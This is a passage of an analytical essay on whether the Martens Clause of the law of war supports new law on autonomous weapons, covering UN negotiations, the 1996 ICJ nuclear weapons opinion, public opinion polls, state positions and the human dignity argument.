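# The Martens Clause and Ethical Arguments in UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons

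## The Martens Clause and the UN meetings where it is invoked

The Martens Clause is a provision in several treaties on the law of war. Under it, people caught up in a war are still protected by custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty rule fits their case. Delegates wrote the first version in 1899, during a quarrel over civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Governments have debated autonomous weapons at UN meetings since 2014. Some of them, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign group Human Rights Watch, cite the clause there as a reason for new law, while other governments answer that existing law is enough. How far the clause helps either side depends on whether it has any legal effect of its own, which lawyers have never settled.

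### Autonomous weapons and the law that governs them

In the Geneva texts, a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. People often cite Israel's Harpy as an early example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor picks up an enemy radar, then dives at the radar and explodes. Nobody chooses the particular radar, whereas the operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the video and decides to fire.

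The definition of lethal autonomous weapons is disputed. Even the word "lethal" is arguable for the Harpy, which targets equipment. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing on the Geneva talks, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch listed three controversial points: whether to include existing defensive systems, what role a human operator must have, and where to draw the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons.

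International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed forces may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Suppose a commander wants to bomb an ammunition depot next to a block of flats. The rule of distinction allows an attack on the depot but never on the residents. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain, and the rule of precautions may require the commander to wait until the flats are empty. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice traced this law to the Hague rules on conduct in battle and the Geneva rules protecting victims of war, two branches that have grown together. This advisory opinion became the main judicial test of the Martens Clause.

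Few participants in the UN talks deny that international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the states' expert group accepted this in its first report, in 2017. Participants disagree about whether the existing rules suffice when a machine selects the target.

### Where the talks take place

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including all the major military powers. The convention is a framework, and the restrictions are in five protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol on LAWS would be added to these. The parties decide by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

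After three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, the CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began work in 2017. Its members are state delegations, so "Experts" is slightly misleading. All parties may take part, and other states, the ICRC, academics and campaign groups attend as observers. In 2023 the parties instructed the Group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. The Group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, for a review conference in November.

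The need for consensus can keep the Group from reaching agreement. Digital Watch recorded that the 2020 round closed without an agreed substantive report, and that in 2021 delegations could not agree on how to reflect their deliberations. The chair of the later rounds, in den Bosch, still preferred a slow agreement that included everyone to a quick one that the militarily significant states would not support.

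The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is the secretariat for these meetings and has no vote. It posted the Chair's drafts, the working papers and the final report on its page for the 2026 sessions, and its support unit sent out the practical notices.

A second track runs through the UN General Assembly in New York, where every member state has a seat and a majority can pass a resolution over objections. The Assembly's resolution 79/62 led to informal consultations on autonomous weapons there in 2025. An older vote, recounted in a pleading by the Government of the United Kingdom (1995) to the International Court of Justice, shows how majority voting differs from Geneva's consensus rule. In December 1994 France moved that the Assembly take no action on a request for the Court's opinion on nuclear weapons. The motion lost by 68 votes to 58, and the request then passed by 78 to 43, with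 38 abstentions. Under a consensus rule, the 43 opposing states would have blocked it. The Assembly track is weak, however, because its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations.

### From a dispute over resistance fighters to a clause about weapons

Delegates codifying the rules of land war at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference deadlocked over the status of civilians who fight an occupier. According to Ticehurst (1997), in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, large military powers wanted to treat such people as irregulars whom an army could execute, while smaller states wanted to count them as lawful combatants. Fyodor Martens, a law professor and Russian delegate, read out a declaration to break the deadlock, and the conference put it in the preamble of its convention. Under it, inhabitants and belligerents would "remain under the protection and the rule" of principles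 of international law in cases the written rules did not cover. Those principles resulted from the usages of civilized peoples, "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience".

Later treaties repeated the formula with changes.

| Treaty | Where the clause stands | Wording that bears on its force |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 | Preamble | Applies "until" states issue a more complete code of the laws of war |
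| Four Geneva Conventions, 1949 | Articles on leaving the treaty | A state that withdraws still owes what the principles require |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 (international conflicts) | Article 1(2) | No time limit; "established custom" replaces the usages of civilized peoples |
| Additional Protocol II, 1977 (civil wars) | Preamble | Names humanity and public conscience but leaves out custom |
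| CCW, 1980 | Preamble | Close to Protocol I, with "at all times" added |

The 1977 drafters of Protocol I dropped the clause's time limit, the part that matters most to anyone arguing that the clause has expired. As Ticehurst noted, the 1973 draft had the clause in its preamble, and the diplomatic conference moved it into an article. The move matters because a preamble helps readers interpret a treaty but does not normally create obligations. The LAWS talks take place under the CCW, which has the clause only in its preamble. Advocates who want a binding version must therefore rely on Protocol I, which the United States has never ratified, or show that the clause is customary law and so binds every state.

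### Three readings

Ticehurst wrote that the clause has no accepted interpretation, and that is still a fair description.

On the narrowest reading, the Martens Clause is a reminder that customary law (rules that states follow in practice because they believe the law requires it) still applies where treaties are silent. Ticehurst attributed this view to the English lawyer Christopher Greenwood. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, replied that custom binds states whether or not anyone reminds them, so on this reading the clause lays down no norm at all. This reply may be too quick, because even a reminder can block the mistaken inference from "no treaty forbids it" to "it is lawful". Some commentators think blocking that inference is the whole point of the clause.

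Antonio Cassese argued in a 2000 article in the *European Journal of International Law* that the clause should guide the interpretation of other rules. Where a rule is in doubt, one should choose the meaning that better fits humanity and public conscience. For example, Protocol I puts duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it is unclear how close to the moment of the strike such a person must be when a machine picks the target. Cassese's reading would favour the more protective answer. He also thought the clause lets lawyers recognise a new customary rule on less evidence of state practice, provided states' conviction is strong. Shahabuddeen objected that no special clause was needed for interpretation, since considerations of humanity already underlie all of IHL. As an aid to interpretation, the clause also cannot help where there is no rule to interpret.

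The widest reading treats humanity and public conscience as an independent standard that can make a weapon unlawful even if no treaty or custom forbids it. Shahabuddeen is the best-known defender of this reading. Ticehurst agreed with him, arguing that otherwise the states that own a weapon can veto any rule against it by withholding consent. Greenwood objected that "the public conscience" is too vague to serve as a separate rule of law and that the idea had attracted little support. Theodor Meron, writing in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2000, took a middle position, that humanity and conscience cannot outlaw a contested weapon by themselves except in extreme cases.

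Ticehurst, though sympathetic, thought that the "principles of humanity" part of the standard added little, because it mostly repeats the existing ban on force beyond military need. If so, a case for a new prohibition depends heavily on the other part, public conscience, which Greenwood found too vague.

### The 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion

In 1994 the General Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. No treaty banned their use outright, so the Martens Clause was an obvious argument for opponents of the weapons to invoke, and the nuclear powers had to say how they interpreted it.

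The United Kingdom applied the reminder reading to nuclear weapons. It began from the premise that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. It conceded that the lack of a specific treaty ban was not enough to make nuclear weapons lawful, but argued that the Martens Clause could not make them unlawful either. That would take a customary rule against them, and since the existence of such a rule was what was in dispute, it said citing the clause "adds little".

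The Russian Federation (1995) went further and argued that the clause had lapsed. It reasoned that the 1899 text was to hold only until states issued a more complete code, and that they had done so in the Geneva Conventions and Protocols of 1949 to 1977, so the clause could now "formally be considered inapplicable". Russia also argued from practice that when states wanted to eliminate a type of weapon, as with poison gas and biological weapons, they wrote a specific treaty, which suggests that they did not think general formulas were enough. The argument about expiry is weak, since the treaties that supposedly completed the code repeat the clause. The argument from practice is better, and it doesn't depend on the clause having expired.

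The Court rejected the Russian view, stating that the clause's "continuing existence and applicability is not to be doubted". It also treated the clause as customary law, which means the clause also applies to states outside Protocol I, and called it an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology. The Court otherwise used the clause sparingly, as confirmation that the principles of IHL apply to nuclear weapons even though they predate those weapons. The judges agreed on this point. Even Judge Stephen Schwebel, who dissented, thought the clause implied that old principles cover later inventions (International Court of Justice, 1996).

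The Court applied the principle of distinction and the ban on unnecessary suffering to decide whether nuclear weapons were lawful. It found their use "scarcely reconcilable" with those requirements and generally contrary to IHL, but could not say whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that conclusion, and the President's casting vote carried it. The majority did not decide whether humanity or public conscience alone could prohibit a weapon.

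Shahabuddeen thought the clause could have supplied the missing answer. He argued that people can only "remain" under the protection of principles that already exist, so the clause cannot refer only to law that may develop later. He also pointed out that the 1977 text lists custom, humanity and public conscience side by side. Because custom alone can create a rule, he reasoned, the three are probably not required together, so principles can also derive from humanity and conscience. He found support in the *Krupp* judgment of 1948, in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg called the preamble containing the clause "much more than a pious declaration".

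Shahabuddeen also relied on the 1899 record. The Belgian delegate Auguste Beernaert had opposed certain draft articles because they gave too little protection, then voted for them once the conference adopted Martens's declaration. Shahabuddeen argued that this made sense only if Beernaert believed the declaration itself would protect people, since custom would have protected them anyway. This evidence is only suggestive. Cassese saw the declaration largely as a diplomatic device for ending a deadlock, and a delegate may accept such a device without having a view on its legal force.

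In this view, the content of the standard changes over time, so it may allow a method of warfare in one age and forbid it in another. The standard also gave Shahabuddeen an answer to the British objection that the legality of a nuclear strike depends on endless combinations of circumstances. A court could find as a fact that any use of nuclear weapons carries grave risks, then ask whether the public conscience accepts those risks under any circumstances.

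Shahabuddeen's reading requires a court to determine what the public conscience is. He would confine the evidence to authoritative sources, chiefly General Assembly resolutions, such as a unanimous one of January 1946 on eliminating atomic weapons and one of 1983 that condemned nuclear war as contrary to human conscience and reason. The majority also considered the Assembly's resolutions on nuclear weapons, but held that they did not prove a customary ban because several had passed against substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. Shahabuddeen did not think the negative votes disqualified the resolutions. He was asking what the world's conscience was, not whether states accepted a rule as law, and a resolution passed by majority could still be good evidence of that conscience. On the reminder reading, a lopsided vote in New York against autonomous weapons would change little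 for the objecting states, which could still withhold their consent in Geneva, whereas on Shahabuddeen's reading the vote would count as evidence against the weapons themselves.

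## Does the Martens Clause require new law on autonomous weapons?

The fullest argument that it does is Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), which the organisation wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Its subject is "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

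1. The Martens Clause applies where treaties do not cover a case, and no treaty specifically covers fully autonomous weapons.
2. The principles of humanity require humane treatment and respect for human life and dignity, which these weapons could not provide.
3. The weapons offend the dictates of public conscience, as the opinions of the public, experts and governments show.
4. States should therefore adopt a treaty that bans their development, production and use.

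Human Rights Watch did not base this argument on any one of the three readings of the clause. It criticised the reminder reading for giving humanity and public conscience no role, but claimed only that the clause at least gives states factors to consider. This caution makes the first three steps easier to accept but the fourth harder to reach, because the clause contains no instruction to write a treaty. On the widest reading, the weapons would already be unlawful and a treaty would only settle doubts. On the reminder reading, public disapproval has no legal effect. "Require" is therefore too strong a word, but the first three steps can provide a reason for new law. The strength of that reason depends on how well each step withstands criticism.

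### Is there a gap?

Critics of the first step reply that general IHL already governs every weapon. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued this in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2013. Distinction and proportionality bind an army that uses an autonomous drone, whatever software the drone runs. Human Rights Watch accepted that these rules apply, but only "in general terms", because the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have imagined a robot that decides for itself when to use force.

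The two sides mean different things by "covered". If general rules are enough to cover a weapon, the Martens Clause would have had nothing to add about nuclear weapons, yet the International Court of Justice cited it in that context while holding that IHL applied. If a weapon is covered only when a specific treaty addresses it, then autonomous weapons are not covered, but neither is any new model of rifle. It is more useful to ask whether the general rules leave something important undecided when no person picks the target.

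A requirement of human control is one candidate for new law. The United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the expert group's session of 3 March 2025, records the United States as saying that IHL "does not require human control as such" and that software may lawfully control an autonomous weapon. The next day, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), Australia supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise, but wanted it moved out of the section on how IHL applies, on the grounds that it is not an existing norm.

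If existing law does not demand human control, that also gives anyone who thinks such control is necessary a reason to want new law. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots made a similar argument in the same debate, saying that existing law does not mention human control and that states now need to write it down because the weapons are autonomous. The omission matters only if an army cannot reliably obey the rules of distinction and proportionality without human control.

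Pakistan suggested another possible gap in existing law. It distinguished targeting law, which governs how forces conduct attacks, from weapons law, which restricts the weapons themselves. It argued that a system with a bias built into its design might discriminate unlawfully wherever an army used it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which Pakistan cited, already obliges parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The example therefore suggests a lack of detail in existing law more than a gap in it. But each state conducts its own reviews, so two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and an agreed standard would make that less likely.

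### Would more precise weapons be more humane?

Human Rights Watch argued that humane treatment depends on compassion, which moves people to limit the harm they do, and on legal and ethical judgement, which they use to work out how. A machine has no compassion because it cannot suffer. On judgement, the report cited the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who found that robots showing minimally ethical behaviour could operate only in constrained environments. It also pointed to the usual test of proportionality, which is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. Finally, it cited the claim by Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger, that most people strongly resist killing, a resistance that machines lack.

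The strongest reply is that a more accurate weapon may save civilians. The United States made this argument to the expert group in working papers on the humanitarian benefits of the technology. Suppose soldiers in a convoy come under fire and shoot back at a building before they know who is inside. An unmanned system, which has no life to protect, could wait, look again and fire at one window. Human Rights Watch conceded that machines lack the fear and anger that lead soldiers to kill civilians. If such systems killed fewer civilians than the soldiers they replaced, banning them in the name of humanity would lead to more civilian deaths.

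*Heed the Call* argued that nobody could program a weapon in advance for every contingency on a battlefield. That argument is weaker now because current systems learn from data and do not need a written rule for each contingency, though they can still fail badly in conditions unlike those they learned from. It is also a prediction about engineering, which better engineering could refute. The report's other argument, that even a weapon that protected life well would violate dignity, does not depend on the weapon's accuracy.

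The argument from compassion has a different weakness. In a footnote, Human Rights Watch classed the weapon as an "actor" that must comply with the principles of humanity. The law normally puts its duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and does not require a weapon such as an artillery shell to show compassion. A defender of existing law can say that the commander supplies the compassion and judgement. Critics can reply that the commander may do so hours before the strike, and about a type of target, without knowing whom the weapon will attack.

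How much that matters depends on what the commander can foresee. The ICRC told the March 2025 session that people must control a weapon's effects, though not necessarily by steering it at every moment. It would prohibit systems whose effects nobody can control, and it would restrict where other systems operate. Human Rights Watch rejected such limits in 2018 because they leave enemy combatants exposed and do not stop the weapons from spreading to forces that ignore the limits. The second objection has some weight, but it also applies to bans, since a force that ignores restrictions may ignore a prohibition. On the evidence about civilian harm alone, the ICRC's position seems easier to defend than a complete ban.

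### What polls show about public conscience

The market research company Ipsos asked people in many countries the same question about autonomous weapons in 2017, 2018 and 2020–21. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) report the results of the later two surveys, which Ipsos conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Respondents read that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons, which, unlike current drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention. They then said how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Two earlier surveys cited by Human Rights Watch gave similar totals.

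| Survey | Respondents | Opposed | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% | 73% of active-duty military personnel opposed |
| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | Over 1,000 people from 54 countries | 56% | 34% of all respondents rejected the weapons because humans should always make life-and-death decisions |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | 56% | 24% not opposed, 19% unsure |
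| Ipsos, 2018 | Adults in 26 countries | 61% | 22% in favour; highest support in India (50%) and Israel (41%) |
| Ipsos, 2020–21 | 20,505 adults in 28 countries | 61% | 21% in favour; majority support only in India (56%) |

Opposition looks broad and fairly steady, but Ipsos warned that its online samples in ten of the 28 countries, including China, India and Russia, were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Ipsos also mentioned moral implications in its question, but no possible benefits. People can also oppose a weapon without thinking it wrong. In the latest Ipsos survey, 66% of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, while 42% worried about technical failures. Opponents made up 61% of respondents, so a large minority of everyone asked, about 40%, gave the first reason, which is the clearest moral objection.

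Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how much public opinion on autonomous weapons depends on the scenario. In his experiment, published in *Research & Politics* in 2016, 48% of the Americans asked without any context opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Others first read that the weapons would protect US troops, or read how effective they were compared with the alternatives. Support rose when the scenario made the weapons seem more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in conflict with the Martens Clause.

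Carpenter, who had run the 2013 survey, criticized this inference in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), arguing that the scenarios presented possible advantages as facts and left out malfunctions and civilian deaths. Carpenter also distinguished conscience from opinion. Conscience restrains people when their interests conflict with it, so finding that some people follow their interests does not show that the restraint is absent. When respondents to the 2013 survey explained their views in their own words, opponents tended to cite moral principles, while most supporters wanted to protect their own forces.

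Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that the experiment had never been presented as a measure of conscience. Because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons at the outset, the experiment left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse. Horowitz added that most people know little about the subject, so a neutral question may record only a passing reaction, and that anyone who claims to speak for humanity should have to meet a high standard.

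Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, agreed with Carpenter that pollsters studying public conscience should ask about the nature of the weapons and leave out particular uses. That approach suits the wording of the clause. But a total ban would have to hold even where the weapons would save soldiers, and Horowitz found that support for the weapons rose in those cases.

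Later research partly supports each side. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) argues that the stability of people's attitudes depends on their moral conviction and on whether they worry about the weapons' inherent nature or their effects. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the Peace Research Center Prague, notes that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on Americans and often used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval.

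For *Beyond Killer Robots*, the largest recent survey, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system ranked last in every country, including China and the United States, when the survey was conducted in January 2026. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was associated with lower support for that system but had no broad link with support for military AI as a whole. This supports Human Rights Watch on the narrow point that people's unease concerns machines that kill on their own rather than military AI in general. It does not show that most people want a ban, because a use can rank last without a majority rejecting it. The survey also did not cover India, Israel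 or Russia.

Polling would carry little legal weight even if it were perfect. Even Judge Shahabuddeen would have looked chiefly to General Assembly resolutions. Human Rights Watch itself wrote that polls are not sufficient alone, and it preferred the views of experts, who have thought longer about the subject. But experts who sign open letters are self-selected, so their letters are not evidence of how common a view is.

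Governments' positions are better evidence. By the 2018 count, 26 states wanted a ban and more than 100 wanted a legally binding instrument. The larger figure relies on a joint statement by the Non-Aligned Movement, but India, a member, is more guarded in its own statements. Human Rights Watch also treated wide agreement on human control as agreement to ban weapons without it. In March 2025 the chair had heard nobody say that human control should not exist, but the United States and Israel objected to the term and others disagreed about what it meant. Such limited agreement cannot establish that the public conscience requires a ban.

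### The precedent of blinding lasers

Human Rights Watch's main precedent is CCW Protocol IV, in which states pre-emptively banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995. The ICRC had convened expert meetings on battlefield lasers from 1989 to 1991. At one meeting, ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck argued that policy considerations could justify restricting a weapon, and that states should pay particular attention to the criteria in the Martens Clause. Several speakers called weapons designed to blind "socially unacceptable". An ICRC campaign then showed the public photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

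The case shows that CCW parties can agree by consensus to ban a weapon before it spreads, and that moral revulsion can help persuade them. It is weaker evidence that the clause itself had any legal effect. The most explicit use of the clause's wording that Human Rights Watch quoted is in a European Parliament resolution from December 1995, after states had adopted the protocol. The fact that states wrote a protocol at all also fits Russia's 1995 argument from practice.

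Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than blinding lasers were. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that blinding lasers are one type of weapon and autonomous weapons a broad class, and thought this made a ban more pressing, but it also makes a ban harder to draft. Negotiators could define the forbidden lasers by an injury, permanent blindness, without restricting rangefinders and other military lasers. Autonomy is a way of choosing targets, and engineers can add it to a missile, a drone or a gun turret. Israel warned the March 2025 session that a loose definition would cover homing missiles that armies have used for decades. A ban would also require states to give up much more than they did in 1995, including, for some, weapons they already own.

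### Four military powers

The United States has the narrowest view of the clause. In 2015 it told the CCW meeting that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though it accepted humanity and public conscience as a framework for discussing the ethics of automation. In March 2025 its main worry was that a vague new standard of human control would conflict with existing rules. It wanted states to set out those rules first and then consider what further standards to adopt, if any, which leaves supporters of new law to show that it is needed.

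Russia argued in 1995 that the Martens Clause had lapsed, but twenty years later it described the clause to the CCW meeting as an integral part of customary law. It has still held, in written submissions to the expert group, that humanity and public conscience cannot be the sole sufficient ground for restricting or prohibiting a weapon. Russia went further than the United States on control, telling the March 2025 session that human control of autonomous weapons was "an absolute rule". But it objected to the word "meaningful", saying the term had no legal content and would lead to endless argument over what counts.

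Israel wanted to delete the paragraph on human control. It said that no consensus document had adopted "human control" as the right description of how people and machines should interact, and that readers could take "context appropriate" control to mean constant real-time supervision. It suggested "appropriate human involvement" instead. It also objected to placing the paragraph in a section on how IHL applies, arguing that some of what it described was not an existing obligation.

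India came closest to the ethical case. It said that handing decisions about force to machines raises "legitimate legal and ethical challenges", above all over who is responsible when something goes wrong. But it wanted any limits to apply to the weapons' use and effects, not the underlying technology. That position conflicts with Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on development and production but allows rules on use. India was also the only country in the 2020–21 Ipsos survey where a majority supported using the weapons, so if polls are evidence of public conscience, the Indian government can cite them too.

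## Human dignity and the decision to kill

According to the human dignity argument, an autonomous weapon wrongs the people it kills even when the attack is accurate and lawful, because a machine determined that they should die. Human Rights Watch used it in *Heed the Call*. The steps are:

1. Every person has a worth that anyone who decides to kill them must take seriously. Enemy soldiers have it too, although the law of war allows other soldiers to kill them.
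2. Taking that worth seriously requires some grasp of what a death is, which machines lack.
3. When a weapon selects its own target, no human being decides that this particular person should die.
4. The killing therefore fails to respect the person, however good its results.

The case for a ban needs a further premise, that this wrong outweighs any lives the weapons might save.

### What would survive a perfect weapon

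Advocates often do not distinguish the dignity argument from two others. One is that machines will make unlawful mistakes, such as shooting a civilian who is carrying a large piece of metal. The other is that nobody will be held responsible for those mistakes, because the commander could not foresee them and no single engineer understood the whole system. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, discussed the three arguments separately in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council.

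Suppose a weapon never erred, attacking only people it could lawfully attack and holding fire the moment one of them surrendered. The argument from mistakes would fail. The argument about responsibility would lose most of its force, since there would be no unlawful killings to answer for. A state could also name a responsible officer in advance and record every strike, two remedies that Heyns listed. The dignity argument would be unaffected. Some other worries would remain, such as Heyns's fear that governments will go to war more readily when they risk none of their own soldiers, but these concern the weapon's wider effects rather than a wrong to the person it kills.

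Heyns made the same distinction, asking whether it might be "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. If it is, he wrote, "no other consideration can justify" using them. In 2013 he still posed this as a question and recommended national moratoria rather than a treaty ban.

### From Heyns to "digital dehumanisation"

In Heyns's version of the argument, a human being must deliberate before deciding to use lethal force, and must take responsibility for each death. He pointed out that people let machines settle line calls in sport but not court cases, and that legal systems avoid trying defendants in their absence. He also argued that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, whereas a machine calibrated to the legal minimum never would. But he asked for a moment of deliberation only "where it may be feasible",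 and it may seldom be feasible in a fast battle.

Heyns had become firmer by April 2016, when he addressed the CCW's expert meeting. He said that people whom machines target "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", which cannot consider whether there is another way out. The point about another way out suits policing better than war, because police may kill only as a last resort, while on the usual reading of IHL a soldier may shoot an enemy combatant without looking for an alternative.

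The Holy See focuses more on the person who gives up the decision. Pope Francis wrote in his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects. In a statement in New York on 22 May 2025, the Holy See (2025) called human control over life and death "not only a matter of legal accountability, but also a moral responsibility". In this version of the argument, the wrong is that people abandon their own duty. It has an advantage over Heyns's version because it does not depend on showing that the victim is any worse off.

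The ICRC joined these ideas together. It held a round table with philosophers, lawyers and engineers in August 2017 and drew its conclusions in the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which it submitted to the expert group. It gave most weight to arguments that hold for simple and sophisticated weapons alike, and found three connected ones:

- **Agency:** a human intention should lie behind each use of force.
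- **Moral responsibility:** people can carry it only if they intend, or at least foresee, what the weapon will do.
- **Dignity:** it matters how a person dies, including how the decision came about, as well as whether they die.

The ICRC added that a soldier can decline to shoot even when the target is lawful, while a machine attacks whenever the data match. But it conceded that nobody has found a clear point at which a decision passes from human to machine. It concluded that the three concerns together would "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons that target people.

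Stop Killer Robots (2025) located the wrong in "digital dehumanisation", which it defined as reducing people to data and then acting on the data in ways that harm them. The campaign told a UN meeting that an autonomous weapon does not see a human being but senses "a collection of data points". This describes the machine accurately, but it is less clear that it identifies what is wrong, because a sniper with a thermal sight also aims at a patch of heat. The difference must be that the sniper knows the patch of heat is a person, so the argument again depends on human agency.

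### One soldier, four weapons

In a hypothetical case, the enemy may lawfully kill a soldier who is alone and far from any civilian. Each of the following weapons would kill the soldier instantly and harm nobody else.

| Weapon | What a person chose | What set off the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | This soldier, at this moment | A sniper's finger |
| Cruise missile | The soldier's command post, at a set time | Arrival at fixed coordinates |
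| Landmine | A stretch of path | The soldier's weight |
| Sensor-profile system | An area, a few hours and a type of target | A match between sensor data and the profile |

Under the dignity argument, a sniper may shoot a soldier with a rifle, even if the sniper hates the enemy and gives no thought to the soldier's worth. It is enough that someone capable of respect made the choice.

The cruise missile is a harder case for the argument. Its planner never sees the soldier and may not know that anyone in particular is inside the command post. If the wrong were that nobody looked at the victim, or that nobody picked out this individual, the missile would be as bad as the autonomous system. Step 3 of the argument therefore needs rewording. The missile's planner did choose a particular place and time, and could have asked who would be there. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon gives it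 a technical description of the target, an area and a period, but does not know which vehicle it will hit, where or when. The ICRC made this distinction in 2018.

Landmines fall on the wrong side of that line, because whoever buries one knows where it is but not who will step on it or when. The US Defense Department's law of war manual states that mines "may be regarded as rudimentary autonomous weapons", and the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons also includes them. A mine reduces its victim to a weight, which is a cruder reduction than any camera makes, so treating people as data cannot be what makes sensor-based weapons distinctively wrong either.

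Only the sensor system sorts people. A mine explodes under anyone heavy enough, while the system compares the soldier with a profile and classes the soldier as someone to kill. Some people may find that more insulting than being killed by a mine. But the same sorting would also lead the system to spare a farmer on the same path, and it is hard to accept that the more selective weapon is the more offensive one.

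The dignity argument seems to apply to both the mine and the sensor system, because in each case a person set general conditions for killing and left the rest to chance. If so, the argument has little to do with artificial intelligence. Heyns accepted the parallel and counted the lack of human decision among the reasons for the landmine ban. The history only partly supports him. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 mainly because of the harm to civilians, but the treaty does not cover mines that a soldier sets off by command, which fits the idea that it matters whether a person triggers the weapon.

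### Objections from philosophers and political scientists

Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, argued in a 2016 book chapter that the debate stretches the concept of dignity too far. He would reserve the word for a small core of basic entitlements, such as those that torture or degradation violates. He thought it makes no difference to the victim whether the weapon has a crew.

One reply is that people can be wronged without noticing any difference. A judge who convicts a guilty defendant by coin toss wrongs the defendant, even though the verdict is correct. But the comparison is weaker than it first appears, because a court owes every defendant a hearing and a soldier owes the enemy nothing similar. The law of war lets an army shell a barracks full of sleeping soldiers without considering any of them individually.

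Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiment cast doubt on how firm public opposition is, criticised the dignity argument in *Daedalus* in 2016. He suggested that objecting to autonomous weapons because they take away a dignified death may romanticise war, since armies have killed impersonally and on an industrial scale since at least the nineteenth century. Defenders of the argument usually answer that old indignities do not excuse new ones. That is true, but they also have to explain why a treaty should ban autonomous weapons and not artillery. They can use the ICRC's distinction to do so, because a gunner still chooses a place and a time. However, it is doubtful that such a limited choice shows any respect for the people being shelled.

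Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who attended the ICRC's round table, tried to supply the missing account of respect in *Ethics & International Affairs* in 2016. He argued that even enemies owe each other minimal recognition as persons, and that convention partly determines which acts express that recognition. This helps explain why people can accept artillery but recoil from a robot. It also means the argument could weaken if soldiers came to regard autonomous weapons as ordinary, since using them might no longer seem disrespectful.

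Amanda Sharkey, the computer scientist whom Human Rights Watch cited on machine ethics, opposes autonomous weapons but doubts that dignity is a sufficient argument against them. In a 2019 article she reviewed the several meanings of the word and advised campaigners not to rely on it alone, but also to use arguments about legal compliance, human control and the risk of war.

None of this addresses the lives that a better weapon might save. Suppose an army can clear a village with infantry, which it expects to kill ten civilians, or with an autonomous system, which it expects to kill two. A ban based on dignity would then spare enemy fighters an indignity, but eight more civilians would be expected to die. The ICRC answered in 2018 that claims of lower civilian risk were contentious and depended on context, while the loss of dignity was a universal concern. That is a fair doubt about actual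 weapons, but it does not resolve the example, which assumes that the autonomous system would kill fewer civilians.

Heyns did address the question, and held that the wrong would override everything else. He offered little support for this beyond strong intuitions, such as people's revulsion at the idea of machines exterminating human beings like vermin. He also conceded in the same United Nations report that future robots might disarm people instead of killing them. A soldier given the choice might prefer to face such a machine. Dignity is easier to defend as a serious objection that large benefits can outweigh. This more modest claim would support a ban for as long as the benefits remain unproven.

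### The ethics session in New York

The General Assembly's informal consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025 included a session on ethical considerations. The philosopher Peter Asaro delivered the *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) for ICRAC, a group of academics who oppose autonomous weapons. He said that ethics had not been the main subject of discussion in the CCW for many years.

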